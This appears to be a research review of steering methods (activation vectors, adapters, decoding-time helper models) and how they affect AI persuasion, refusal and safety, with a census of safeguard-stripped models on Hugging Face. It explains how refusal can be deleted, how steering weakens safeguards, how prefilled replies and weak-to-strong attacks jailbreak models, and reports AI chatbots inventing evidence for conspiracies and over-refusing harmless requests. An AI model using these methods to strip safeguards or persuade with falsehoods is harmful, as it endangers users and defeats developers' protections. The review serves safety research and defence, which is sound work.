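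Just over half of the people who used a biased chatbot noticed the bias. It influenced them about as much as those who didn't notice, though the sample was too small to be sure. The chatbots used similar persuasive techniques but emphasised different themes, such as safety and veterans for one and equality for the other. Fact-checking would do little against bias in emphasis. Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only straight after the conversation and did not score the chatbots' accuracy. They also chose unfamiliar topics, which probably made opinions easier to change.

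### What makes a model persuasive

A much larger set of experiments tested whether extra training makes a model better at persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

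The strongest model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points. By the study's estimates, scaling up a model with a hundredfold increase in computing power would add 3.2 points, slightly less than the 3.5-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Of the eight strategies tested, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, raising the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

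The result most relevant to steering modules concerns the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, on a par with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, when a second model chose each reply from at least 12 candidates by predicting which would change the person's mind most. Hackenburg and colleagues also fine-tuned this Llama and a much larger one on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which is the step closest to training an adapter. The average gain from fine-tuning was 0.3 points, indistinguishable from zero.

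Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that actors with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems this way. That may be right, but the experiment used resources that such actors would lack. The model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o, trained on more than 56,000 conversations with real people. Like a steering module, it leaves the small model's weights unchanged, but it is neither small nor cheap to build. Actors who obtained a stolen or shared copy would avoid most of that cost.

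Some methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Across all conditions, automated checking rated 81% of claims accurate. Picking replies for persuasiveness lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, and asking the March version of GPT-4o for facts lowered its share from 78% to 62%. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so lying was probably not what persuaded people.

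One month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so an initial shift of 9 points would have shrunk to between 3 and 4. This is the only evidence from the three sets of experiments on people that such effects last, and it concerns ordinary policy questions. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggested that AI could become more persuasive than elite human persuaders, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since reported that AI persuades better than experts do.

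### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, came closer to testing harmful values on people. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory for about five to ten minutes. In most of the experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

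| Model | Change in belief when arguing for | Change in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, refusals removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

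In the first two rows, removing the model's refusals made little difference to how well it persuaded people. GPT-4o fine-tuned to remove its safeguards was 1.7 points more persuasive than the standard version, which could easily be chance. The training had almost no refusals to remove, since the standard model already tried to promote the conspiracy 97% of the time. Refusal removal would matter more for a model like GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory when told to argue for it and lowered belief by 14 points. The experiments did not include a version of GPT-5.2 with its safeguards removed.

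An instruction to use only accurate claims cut the standard model's effect by almost two thirds. Hackenburg and colleagues found that lying did not help, but they studied different topics, and there are far more true arguments for or against a tax than for a faked moon landing. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the truthful model refused to make the case. In the rest, it still raised belief by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Extremist arguments often do the same, so a rule against false statements would not stop all of them.

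After the conversation, everyone whom the chatbot had tried to convince learned that it might have misled them and talked to a second chatbot that rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this correction lowered belief by 19 points, to below its starting level. Costello and colleagues could not ethically send people home misinformed, so they measured belief only within the session, and it is unknown how long the false beliefs would have lasted without a correction.

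### From a change of opinion to radicalisation

Radicalisation usually means coming to accept violence or the subjection of others for a cause, often over months and in the company of people who already do. A paid survey participant moving a slider by 12 points falls far short of that. In the fourth of Costello and colleagues' experiments, which used the newer models, there was only a weak effect on willingness to post about a belief, a first step towards acting on it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 raised belief by more than 20 points, but the share of people willing to post in support of the theory rose by only about 9 points, and the rise was not clearly more than chance for either model. Arguing against the theories changed what people would post far more. Participants may hold back from posting because they worry about their reputation, and that worry would be weaker in a group where everyone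 agrees.

Average shifts may also be the wrong measure for extremist recruitment, because a recruiter needs large shifts in very few people, whereas a political campaign cares about small shifts in many. In the experiment with the stripped-down GPT-4o, 7% of those who heard the case for a conspiracy moved by 40 points or more. Costello and colleagues had excluded firm believers and firm sceptics, so everyone in that 7% started out undecided, and the figure can't be applied to people already drawn to a movement or to people who reject it.

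Exposure in everyday life could be lower or higher than in these experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-heavy political conversations outside a study. But the longest treatment in any of these experiments was a few short conversations, and some people talk to the same chatbot daily for months.

None of the three groups tested an extremist model on participants, and such experiments appear to be rare. They are ethically difficult because a successful one would harm the participants. The groups also didn't use adapters trained to give a model a particular outlook. They instructed chatbots to argue for specific positions, and participants knew that they were talking to an AI about politics or a conspiracy theory. A model steered toward certain values might instead promote those values in advice about a job or a divorce, where users have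 no reason to expect persuasion.

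## Experiments on steering through internal activations

Most of the evidence about the dangers of steering vectors concerns whether models refuse harmful requests. Much of the harm in these experiments was accidental, in that researchers steered a model towards something harmless and found that it had also become easier to misuse.

### Finding and applying a vector

A company may want a model to answer in JSON, a strict format that other software can read. To build a steering vector for this, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, ran each of 400 requests through the model twice, once as written and once with an added instruction to answer in JSON. They recorded the activations at the last token of each version. The vector v is the average activation with the instruction minus the average without it.

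Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. If the averages are (5, 2, 1) with the instruction and (2, 2, 0) without it, their difference v is (3, 0, 1). The second number might reflect the topic, which cancels because both sets contain the same requests. Adding half of v to a new activation of (2, 4, 1) gives (3.5, 4, 1.5), which is closer to what the model would have computed if the user had asked for JSON.

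Xiong and colleagues adjusted the steering strength at each token to bring every activation up to the average level for prompts that requested the format. The share of valid JSON answers rose from 61% to 74% in Llama 2 7B, and by 6 and 12 percentage points in two other models. The layer matters too, so researchers usually try several and keep one where the vector has a clear effect.

Researchers can also delete a direction by subtracting from each activation its component along v. Adding a direction tests whether the direction is enough to produce a behaviour, and deleting it tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

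### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the internal activations that harmful and harmless instructions produced in 13 open chat models. The models came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model, they found one direction that largely controlled refusal. Deleting it made the models answer harmful requests they had previously declined, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. When asked for the health benefits of yoga, a Gemma model with the direction added replied that the information could be dangerous.

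The effect of removing the direction depended on the model and its standing instructions. Three Llama 2 models had attack success rates of 61% to 80% on 159 harmful requests without Meta's default safety prompt, but only 4% to 23% with it. Three Qwen models had rates of 75% to 84% either way. People who run a model themselves can leave the prompt out, so the higher rates are the better guide to misuse.

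Researchers still extract the direction in much the same way, as *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) does in the newer Qwen3-8B. But *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two findings that show a single direction is a simplification. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

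*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and similar behaviour, including declining hate speech and asking for missing information. In a Gemma model, the overlap between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical, and some pairs were almost unrelated. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect. The model refused both harmful and harmless requests more often, and the main difference was how it worded the refusal.

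Deleting the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities. Deleting a single direction computed from all 11 kinds of refusal suppressed refusals of every kind. Refusal therefore has several components inside a model, but deleting one direction is often enough to disable most of it.

### Innocent traits that weaken refusal

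A vector for some other trait may point partly opposite to the direction for refusal, in which case steering towards that trait also makes the model less safe. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (March 2026) tested this in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* on six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They built vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and "self-awareness" and sent the steered models 100 harmful requests. In a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, steering towards self-awareness raised the attack success rate from 4% to 42%. Adding a simple jailbreak template raised it to 80%.

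That is an extreme case. Averaged over all traits and strengths, steering changed this model's rate, up or down, by only 3.3 points on its own and by 16 to 21 points under the two templates. Steering also accounts for only part of the 80%. It raised a rate by at most 57 points anywhere in the audit, so the template must have succeeded at least 23% of the time without steering.

A trait's name was a poor guide to the effect of steering towards it. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made models harder to jailbreak, though they also refused more harmless requests, while steering towards openness generally made them easier to jailbreak.

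The vector's overlap with the refusal direction was a much better predictor of the change in attack success. Under one of the templates, the correlation between the two was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models, but the smallest model showed no such relationship. When Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from their vectors, the effect on attack success shrank by only 11% to 25% across models. Overlap is therefore a good warning sign, but it seems to be a minor part of the cause. Li and colleagues suggest that the vectors also disturb other refusal directions, or that later layers recreate the removed component.

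Xiong and colleagues studied a more typical commercial setting, in which the developer steers the model and the attacker can only send prompts. Besides the JSON vector, they made a compliance vector to stop a model from refusing harmless requests. In Llama 3 8B, it cut needless refusals from 2% to zero but raised the attack success rate on 400 harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. This is a terrible trade, though not a very surprising one, since they made the vector by contrasting refusals with acceptances.

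The JSON result is more surprising because a file format has nothing to do with safety. In Llama 2 7B, the JSON vector raised the attack success rate from 0% to 11.5%. It also helped an automated attack that keeps rewriting a request until the model complies, raising that attack's success rate from 77% to 89%. The compliance vector raised it to 95%.

### First words and shifted representations

Xiong and colleagues offer two linked explanations. The first builds on the finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. They found that the next-word probabilities of the steered and original models differed most in those tokens. A JSON answer opens with a bracket rather than an apology, and once a reply has begun that way, the model tends to continue with an answer.

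The second explanation concerns how the model represents the request. Suppose the model computes a harm score w·h from the activation h and refuses when the score exceeds a threshold. Adding αv to the activation changes the score by α(w·v), whatever the request. Say the threshold is 2, a request for a weapon scores 3 and a request for a recipe scores −1. If a vector lowers every score by 1.5, the model answers the weapon request and still answers the recipe request. A developer who tested the vector only on harmless requests would not notice the change.

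In support, Xiong and colleagues report that the compliance vector moved 61% of harmful prompts to the harmless side of a boundary, and the JSON vector moved 58%. This evidence is weak because they drew the boundary on a two-dimensional map of the activations that distorts the distances between them, and because the two shares are almost equal even though the compliance vector did more damage. The evidence on first words is more direct, because it comes from the probabilities that determine what the model writes.

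### Random directions

*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) steered models in random directions rather than along a trait direction. The models had 3 to 70 billion weights and complied with none of 100 harmful requests when unsteered. Random steering raised compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. Averaged across 1,000 random vectors, compliance was 4.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% in Qwen2.5 7B. The judge counted gibberish as safe, so it did not inflate these figures.

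The steering vector was large. In Llama, it was three quarters as long as the average activation, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell by less than 1%.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested 1,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate model that breaks activations down into features, many of which match a recognisable concept. These raised compliance by the same average of 4.6%. Of the 1,000 features, 353 made the model comply with at least five of the requests, and the most effective included "brand identity" and verbs that express possibility. A feature that worked on one request usually failed on others, so testing a vector on a few harmful prompts would not show that it is safe. The researchers also combined random vectors into one that raised compliance on new requests about fourfold on average. With this vector, compliance reached 63% in one Falcon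 model but fell in a Qwen model.

The harmful features had almost no overlap with the refusal direction, which suggests that overlap doesn't fully explain the loss of safety. The results fit the idea of a safety basin better, since a big enough step in almost any direction makes the model somewhat less safe. Vectors that point against refusal may reduce safety further.

### Separating the harm from the intended effect

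In August, two of the researchers behind the March audit reported a remedy in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026). They searched for the direction whose removal from a vector best restored refusal of harmful requests, instead of assuming, as before, that it was the refusal direction. The vector had to keep its intended effect, and the model could not start refusing harmless requests. They tested vectors for power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) on three models, each under seven attack conditions.

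| Average attack success rate | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed from vector | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed from vector | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors kept between 88% and 113% of the original effect on average, depending on the model. The correction also worked against three kinds of attack that Li and Kasneci had not used in the search. However, refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding questions rose by up to about 4 points compared with the original vectors.

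In one test, removing two directions lowered attack success slightly further but cut the intended effect by more than half. The harmful part of a vector seems largely separable from the intended effect, at least for these three traits. Li and Kasneci chose them because they were the easiest to steer. The correction protects developers from accidents, but an attacker would have no reason to apply it.

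### Steering that spares harmless requests

Developers can also add the refusal direction as a defence against jailbreaks, but on its own this makes the model refuse far too many harmless requests. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, found that it raised Llama 3.1 8B's success in resisting seven kinds of attack from 48% to 100%. But the model then answered only 4% of harmless questions with alarming wording, down from 92%.

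AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with one that depends on the activation:

h′ = h + αMh

Sheng and colleagues choose the matrix M so that Mh is close to zero for harmless requests and close to the refusal direction for malicious ones. For example, if harmless requests always give activations whose third number is zero, such as (4, 1, 0), and a jailbreak gives (4, 1, 2), then a matrix that multiplies the refusal direction by half the third number adds nothing to the harmless activations and adds the whole refusal direction to the jailbreak's. M acts only in the null space of the harmless activations, which is the set of directions in which they have no component. Real activations have a small component in every direction, so the method treats the directions with the smallest components as if they were empty, and the activations for harmless requests remain almost unchanged.

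With AlphaSteer, Llama resisted 92% of attacks and still answered 91% of the alarming-sounding questions, and its score on school mathematics did not fall. Resistance rose from 21% to 97% in a Qwen model and from 25% to 98% in a Gemma model, while average scores on ordinary tasks fell by less than 2 points. Lowet and Kurzeja's constitutional vectors also vary with the activation, but they made models refuse harmless requests noticeably more often. AlphaSteer's weakest result was on Llama, where attacks written in cipher succeeded 37% of the time. Sheng and colleagues did not establish whether AlphaSteer works on large reasoning models.

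They warn that someone could build the same kind of module around the reversed refusal direction. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) gives a similar warning about safety directions in general. A reversed AlphaSteer could be hard to notice because the model would behave normally on harmless requests.

### What limits steering vectors as a tool of misuse

Steering vectors are better at removing refusals than at giving a model new values. Li and Kasneci's power-seeking vector raised a judge's rating of Qwen2.5 7B by only 1.1 points on a scale of 0 to 10, even though power-seeking was among the easiest traits to steer. But Chen and colleagues' persona vectors produced larger changes of character, and *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering can also produce broad misbehaviour.

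An attacker can strengthen the effect by steering harder, but the text soon deteriorates. When Korznikov and colleagues tested one harmful request on a Falcon model, compliance peaked at 3% and then fell as stronger steering turned the answers into nonsense. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) calls this sensitivity to steering strength a critical drawback of the standard methods. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that steering moves activations to points that almost no prompt would produce, and *Activation Flow* (2026) cites evidence that fits this. Deleting the refusal direction avoids most of the problem, and Arditi and colleagues found that it had little effect on other abilities.

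A vector's effect also varies from one input to the next. Earlier studies reviewed by Li and colleagues found that many vectors work poorly on text unlike that used to make them, and that some barely work at all. *SteeringSafety* compared several steering methods on three models and found that both the effect and the loss of safety depended on the combination of method, model and type of harm. An attacker would therefore have to test each vector on each model. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) may reduce that work, since it predicts which features will respond to a small push and which will disturb neighbouring features. It acknowledges that this could help people suppress refusals, but the same predictions could help a safety team find risky vectors before using them.

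The most practical limit is that someone has to add the vector every time the model runs. A person who wants strangers to use a steered model must therefore host it or persuade them to install the vector, whereas a merged adapter is already part of the model's weights. Removing refusals is again an exception, since people can permanently delete the refusal direction, as they did with GLM-5.3. The limit is also weaker when people share vectors. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) shows that someone can tamper with the data used to make a shared vector, so that a person who installs it to change a model's formatting also unknowingly weakens its safeguards.

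## Experiments on steering at decoding time

In decoding-time steering, small helper models adjust a large model's next-token scores. This requires less access to the large model than a steering vector does. Researchers developed the method to make generated text less offensive and to adapt large models with less compute. Others then used it to undo safeguards and, more recently, to strengthen them.

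### Small models that guide a large one

*DExperts* trained one small model on inoffensive online comments and another on toxic ones, and used the difference between their scores to steer GPT-2. GPT-2 generated 25 continuations of each of 10,000 harmless prompts, with and without steering. According to an automated classifier, steering reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 52% to about 13%, and the smallest pair of steering models worked as well as the largest. Human raters saw a smaller difference. They picked the steered text as less toxic only about 10% more often than they picked the original, probably in part because most single continuations of a harmless prompt are not toxic anyway.

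The same paper contains a direct test of reversing a module. The researchers trained one helper on positive film reviews and one on negative reviews, then ran the pair at the same strength, once with a positive sign and once with a negative sign. Given neutral prompts, GPT-2 wrote positive text half of the time without steering, 94% of the time with the positive sign, and 4% with the negative sign. Steering in either direction made the text less natural by the same amount. So the sign argument holds in practice, at least for tone.

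Turning cheerful prompts gloomy was easier than the reverse. Changing the tone could also change what a sentence claimed. When the researchers used the steering modules on a model that rewrites sentences, it turned a sentence calling oat milk tasty and good for the environment into one calling it toxic and bad for the environment. The researchers warn that someone could use the method to generate extremist text.

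*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) used the same arithmetic to find out what a model learns at each stage of training. Suppose a user asks where Yo-Yo Ma was born. A small chat model has learned to answer with a place but lacks the information to pick the right one. A large untuned model has that information but may not answer the question as asked. Tuning changes the small model's scores, and adding that change to the large model's scores produces the right city. Across three model families, this combination achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that a large tuned model has over a small one.

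GPT-4 judged accuracy in those tests and agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time. When the researchers checked a sample of the disagreements, they sided with GPT-4 in 77% of those cases.

Mitchell and colleagues also tuned one small model only to be helpful and another only to avoid harm, then mixed the two corrections in different proportions as a 70-billion-weight model generated text. This let them adjust the balance between helpfulness and caution without retraining any model. A provider could use this method to make a model more careful, but someone could also apply only the helpfulness correction, which would give the large model no tuning to avoid harm.

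Liu and colleagues call their version of the method proxy-tuning. Their main result is that it closed 88% of the gap between the untuned Llama 2 70B and its chat version, averaged over very different abilities.

| Llama 2 70B | Untuned | Guided by 7B helpers | Tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations of hateful text | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Answers preferred to an older OpenAI model's | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
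| Truthful answers to misleading questions | 60.0% | 92.3% | 85.8% |
| School mathematics problems solved | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |

The small helper models passed on all of the caution but only about half of the improvement in mathematics. Safety behaviour therefore seems to be among the easiest behaviours to transfer from a small model to a large one, but the arithmetic does not restrict the transfer to good behaviour.

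### Access, vocabulary and running costs

Steering this way requires reading the large model's probabilities and choosing each next token. People who run the model can always do both, but API users can do so only if the API allows it. When Liu and colleagues tried proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5, OpenAI's API returned only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partial answer, so they could steer only one-token answers. On multiple-choice questions about recent news, the model's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%.

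A shared vocabulary is less strictly necessary. Liu and colleagues point to techniques for combining models with different vocabularies, but did not need to use any.

When Liu and colleagues ran the three models one after another, proxy-tuning took about 2.4 times as long as a directly tuned model at 13 billion parameters and about 1.5 times as long at 70 billion. A trial version that spread the models over three GPUs ran at about normal speed.

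Mitchell and colleagues saved time with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and larger models check them all at once. This works because the small tuned model usually picks the same token as the full combination of models. It raised the speed on one set of questions from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second, faster than a 70-billion-parameter model running alone.

### Attacks on the models of 2023

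Researchers tested the best-known attacks of this kind on open models from 2023, so the results are now dated. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025, first released in 2024) showed that small models could undo the safety behaviour of a model ten times their size. The attack success rate was at least 99% on all five open models tested.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Emulated Disalignment* that a public pair of models, one from before safety training and one from after, holds enough information to reverse that training without further training. Across four model families, 27% to 58% of the replies produced this way were harmful, compared with 15% to 27% for the models from before safety training.

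Zhao and colleagues also describe work by Huang and colleagues (2023) on ordinary sampling settings, which control how randomly software picks each token. Huang and colleagues found that these settings alone could weaken safeguards, but not when a system prompt was present.

The 99% figure is less impressive for the Vicuna and InternLM models, which already answered at least 85% of the harmful requests before the attack. The two Llama 2 models are a better test, because they originally answered about 1% of the requests or fewer. An attacker who only wanted compliance could have used the small model alone, since it complied nearly as often. However, two automated judges rated the large model's answers as more harmful than the small model's.

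The theory left open whether reversing safety training produces harmful behaviour or just broken text. Zhou and colleagues found that it can do either. Harmfulness rose and then fell as the reversal got stronger, much as Xu and colleagues found for adapters and vectors. Zhou and colleagues also trained models to different levels of safety. Reversing a safer model generally produced a more harmful one, but at the highest levels of safety the reversed models tended to give replies too brief to be of much use. Both studies scored the harmfulness of individual replies, so they are better evidence about lost safeguards than about a new outlook.

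None of these experiments tested a current reasoning model, and their success rates can't be applied to models released in 2025 or 2026. But the weakness these attacks exploit has persisted. Zhao and colleagues found that safe and unsafe models differ mainly in the first few tokens of a reply, and in 2026 Anthropic's testers still got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 92% of the time by supplying the start of its reasoning. Decoding-time attacks therefore seem likely to work on at least some current open models, though this is inferred from a related attack rather than tested directly.

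A developer can make Zhou and colleagues' attack harder by publishing only the safety-trained version of a model. This would be a partial obstacle at best, because the attack also had some success with pairs of models from different families.

### Defences that run beside the model

Bach and colleagues reported the largest defensive effect in November 2025, using the same kind of pair as Zhou and colleagues but pushing in the opposite direction. Their correction cut the success rate of attacks with a four-token opening from 47.5% to 0.2% on Llama 3.1 8B. The tokens it suppressed were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were openly harmful. Safety training apparently changes a model's whole writing style, and the correction reinforces that style along with the model's caution.

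Most of the model's scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by about a point or less, though its score on ToxiGen, a hate-speech benchmark, fell by nearly five points. None of the tests measured whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. The four-token opening was also short, and Bach and colleagues used longer ones to test a different method, which trains the correction into the weights. They developed it because running two models for every reply is hard at scale.

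In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) wanted Llama 2 13B to be able to recover after a bad start, and they tried openings of up to 40 tokens. They trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, to do this and used it to guide the larger model, which they did not retrain. Just adding TinyLlama's preferences did not work well, because a strong correction made the large model much worse at mathematics and a weak one did too little for safety.

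One method monitors how often a small model and a large model agree. The small model drafts a few tokens and the large one checks them. On ordinary questions the two mostly agree, and the software relies mainly on the large model. When a harmful request comes with an answer that already begins by complying, the small model tends to refuse while the large one continues the answer. Agreement drops, and the software starts considering the small model's refusals even if the large model assigns them a low probability.

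On Llama 2 13B, this reduced the attack success rate from 25–32%, depending on the length of the opening, to 3–8%. On the less cautious Vicuna 7B, the rate fell from 66–69% to 10–15%. Because the small model drafts the text, the defended Llama 2 13B took 71% of the usual time per token. The rate of needless refusals, measured on Llama 2 7B, rose by less than one percentage point.

The guide mainly hurt mathematics, where Llama 2 13B's score fell from 32.3 to 26.5. Retraining all of Llama 2 7B gave it similar protection but damaged its mathematics more than the guide did. Wang and colleagues did not test models with more than 13 billion weights, where the gap in ability between guide and model would be wider. That gap caused their difficulties in the first place.

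*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) first steered Qwen2.5 7B away from an uncensored version of itself at every token. This cut the share of harmful replies from 12.3% to 6.6%, but it ruined replies that had needed no correction. The share of these that GPT-4o preferred to its own answers fell from 64.5% without steering to almost zero at full strength.

CARE holds back the latest 40 tokens from the user while a separate guard model checks the text. If the guard finds a problem, CARE deletes those tokens and has the model try again, up to five times. When Hu and colleagues applied the earlier correction only during these retries, 4.6% of replies were harmful and the quality score was 49.6. When they had the model write a brief criticism of its own answer and continue from there, 4.5% of replies were harmful and the quality score was 56.0.

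The version with self-criticism changes the text that the model continues from instead of steering the probabilities, and it reduces harm by almost exactly as much as steering did. Most of CARE's benefit therefore seems to come from checking and deleting text. Users wait for an average of 57 tokens, including the first 40, which implies about four rewrites for every ten replies. An automated classifier measured the harm, and it may miss some of what the guard model misses.

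### Why the defences do not protect open copies

Like Lowet and Kurzeja's modules, these defences are for whoever controls the servers. The guide, the guard model and the software that combines them are separate from the weights, so a person who downloads the model can leave them out. Anyone who has the two models that Bach and colleagues' defence needs could even use them to steer the opposite way.

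Some of these results are less useful than they look because of the attack they test. Bach and colleagues and Wang and colleagues concentrated on attackers who write the beginning of the model's reply. A provider can often forbid this, as Anthropic does with the reasoning of its Claude models. People who run their own copy can always do it, but they can also leave out the defence. The results therefore matter most to providers that let customers start a reply, although the protection also extends to ordinary jailbreaks to some extent. On Llama 2, Wang and colleagues' method matched or beat the strongest alternatives against three other attacks, but on Vicuna it did slightly worse than two of those alternatives.

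### Compared with adapters

Decoding-time steering has lost most of its cost advantage for attackers. Zhao and colleagues presented their method as a way to avoid the expense of fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model, and estimated that it added about 20% to the computation for each query. But in the same year, *Badllama 3* reported removing the safety training from a model of that size for less than $2.50. An attacker pays for an adapter once, and merging it into the model leaves the running cost unchanged, whereas helper models make every word more expensive to generate. Decoding-time steering may still save a worthwhile amount on much larger models, but anyone who can run one already has expensive hardware.

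An adapter is also easier to pass on unnoticed than decoding-time steering, because it can be merged into the model's weights. Decoding-time steering leaves the large model's file identical to the developer's original, so comparing the two would reveal nothing, but the file is also no more dangerous than the original. To reproduce the steering, strangers would have to install something extra, as they would with a steering vector. This difference disappears when the attacker hosts a chatbot, because users see only the text it writes.

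Decoding-time steering is easier to transfer between models than a LoRA. A LoRA fits the matrices of one model, so a larger model needs a new one, whereas a pair of helpers can steer any model that has the same vocabulary. Liu and colleagues used one pair of 7-billion-weight models to steer both the 13-billion and the 70-billion versions of Llama 2. *DExperts* used GPT-2 helpers on a small GPT-3 model and reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 52% to 11%. This could be valuable to a safety team, which could train one small pair of helpers and use it on several models.

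Decoding-time steering can also work on closed models that have no fine-tuning service, but only if the provider returns the token probabilities that the method adjusts. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025), a review of attacks, notes that such methods may become less effective when an API hides these probabilities. If the provider returns them for only the top few tokens, an outsider can choose only among those tokens. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested closed models, and opportunities to do so have since narrowed. In the 2025 survey of model endpoints on OpenRouter, fewer than a quarter returned any probabilities.

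If companies withhold a model's output probabilities, legitimate customers lose a way to adapt the model without access to its weights, which is why Liu and colleagues had urged companies to share them. Withholding them also does nothing to protect open models, since anyone who runs one can read the probabilities directly.

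## What is observed in public model repositories and known misuse

People who remove a model's safeguards often publish the result on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, so outsiders can count at least some of these models. In July 2026, the site hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

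Two censuses used more than the models' labels. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) traced how people had built models and training sets from earlier ones. Starting from about 1,200 models known to lack safeguards, they used a neural network to infer which others lacked them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a keyword search of the site, after which GPT-5 sorted the results.

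| Count | Period covered | Models found |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | March 2022 to March 2025 | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 12,182 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | over 6,500 |

The last figure is the smallest because it includes only labelled models, so the table does not show a decline. Most of the models in both censuses are copies of other models, compressed by storing each weight less precisely so that they fit on a laptop. These copies make up about two thirds of the models that 10a Labs found and three quarters of those that Lin and colleagues found. 10a Labs puts the number of originals at 3,471.

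In Lin and colleagues' data, new uploads rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month until November 2025, when a free tool let users remove a model's refusals with a single command. The rate then rose to about 338 a month, and the number of accounts publishing such models grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are each the base for about 30% of the modified models. Chinese models were the base for 1% of new uploads in early 2024, but their share has been around half since the spring of 2025. 10a Labs attributes the increase to Qwen's wide use, not to a preference for Chinese models among people who remove safeguards. Small models are the most popular, and 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion weights.

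These are a small part of Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 2 million models of every kind on the site, and 12,182 would be 0.6% of that total.

Taking a model down has a limited effect on supply because other accounts have usually copied it already. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies in 10a Labs' census. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, but 10a Labs reports that other copies remain elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found a third of the models they studied on at least one of five other hosting sites.

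### What the counts miss

Download figures overstate the problem. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies a total of about 179 million. But seven of the ten most downloaded models, with about 73 million downloads between them, are ordinary general-purpose releases. Nobody had to modify these because their developers never gave them strong safeguards. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) reports that 249 of 714,018 models across the site account for 80% of all downloads, so most uploads probably have few users.

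One person may download the same file many times for automated tests, while a file downloaded once can be used to run a website with thousands of visitors.

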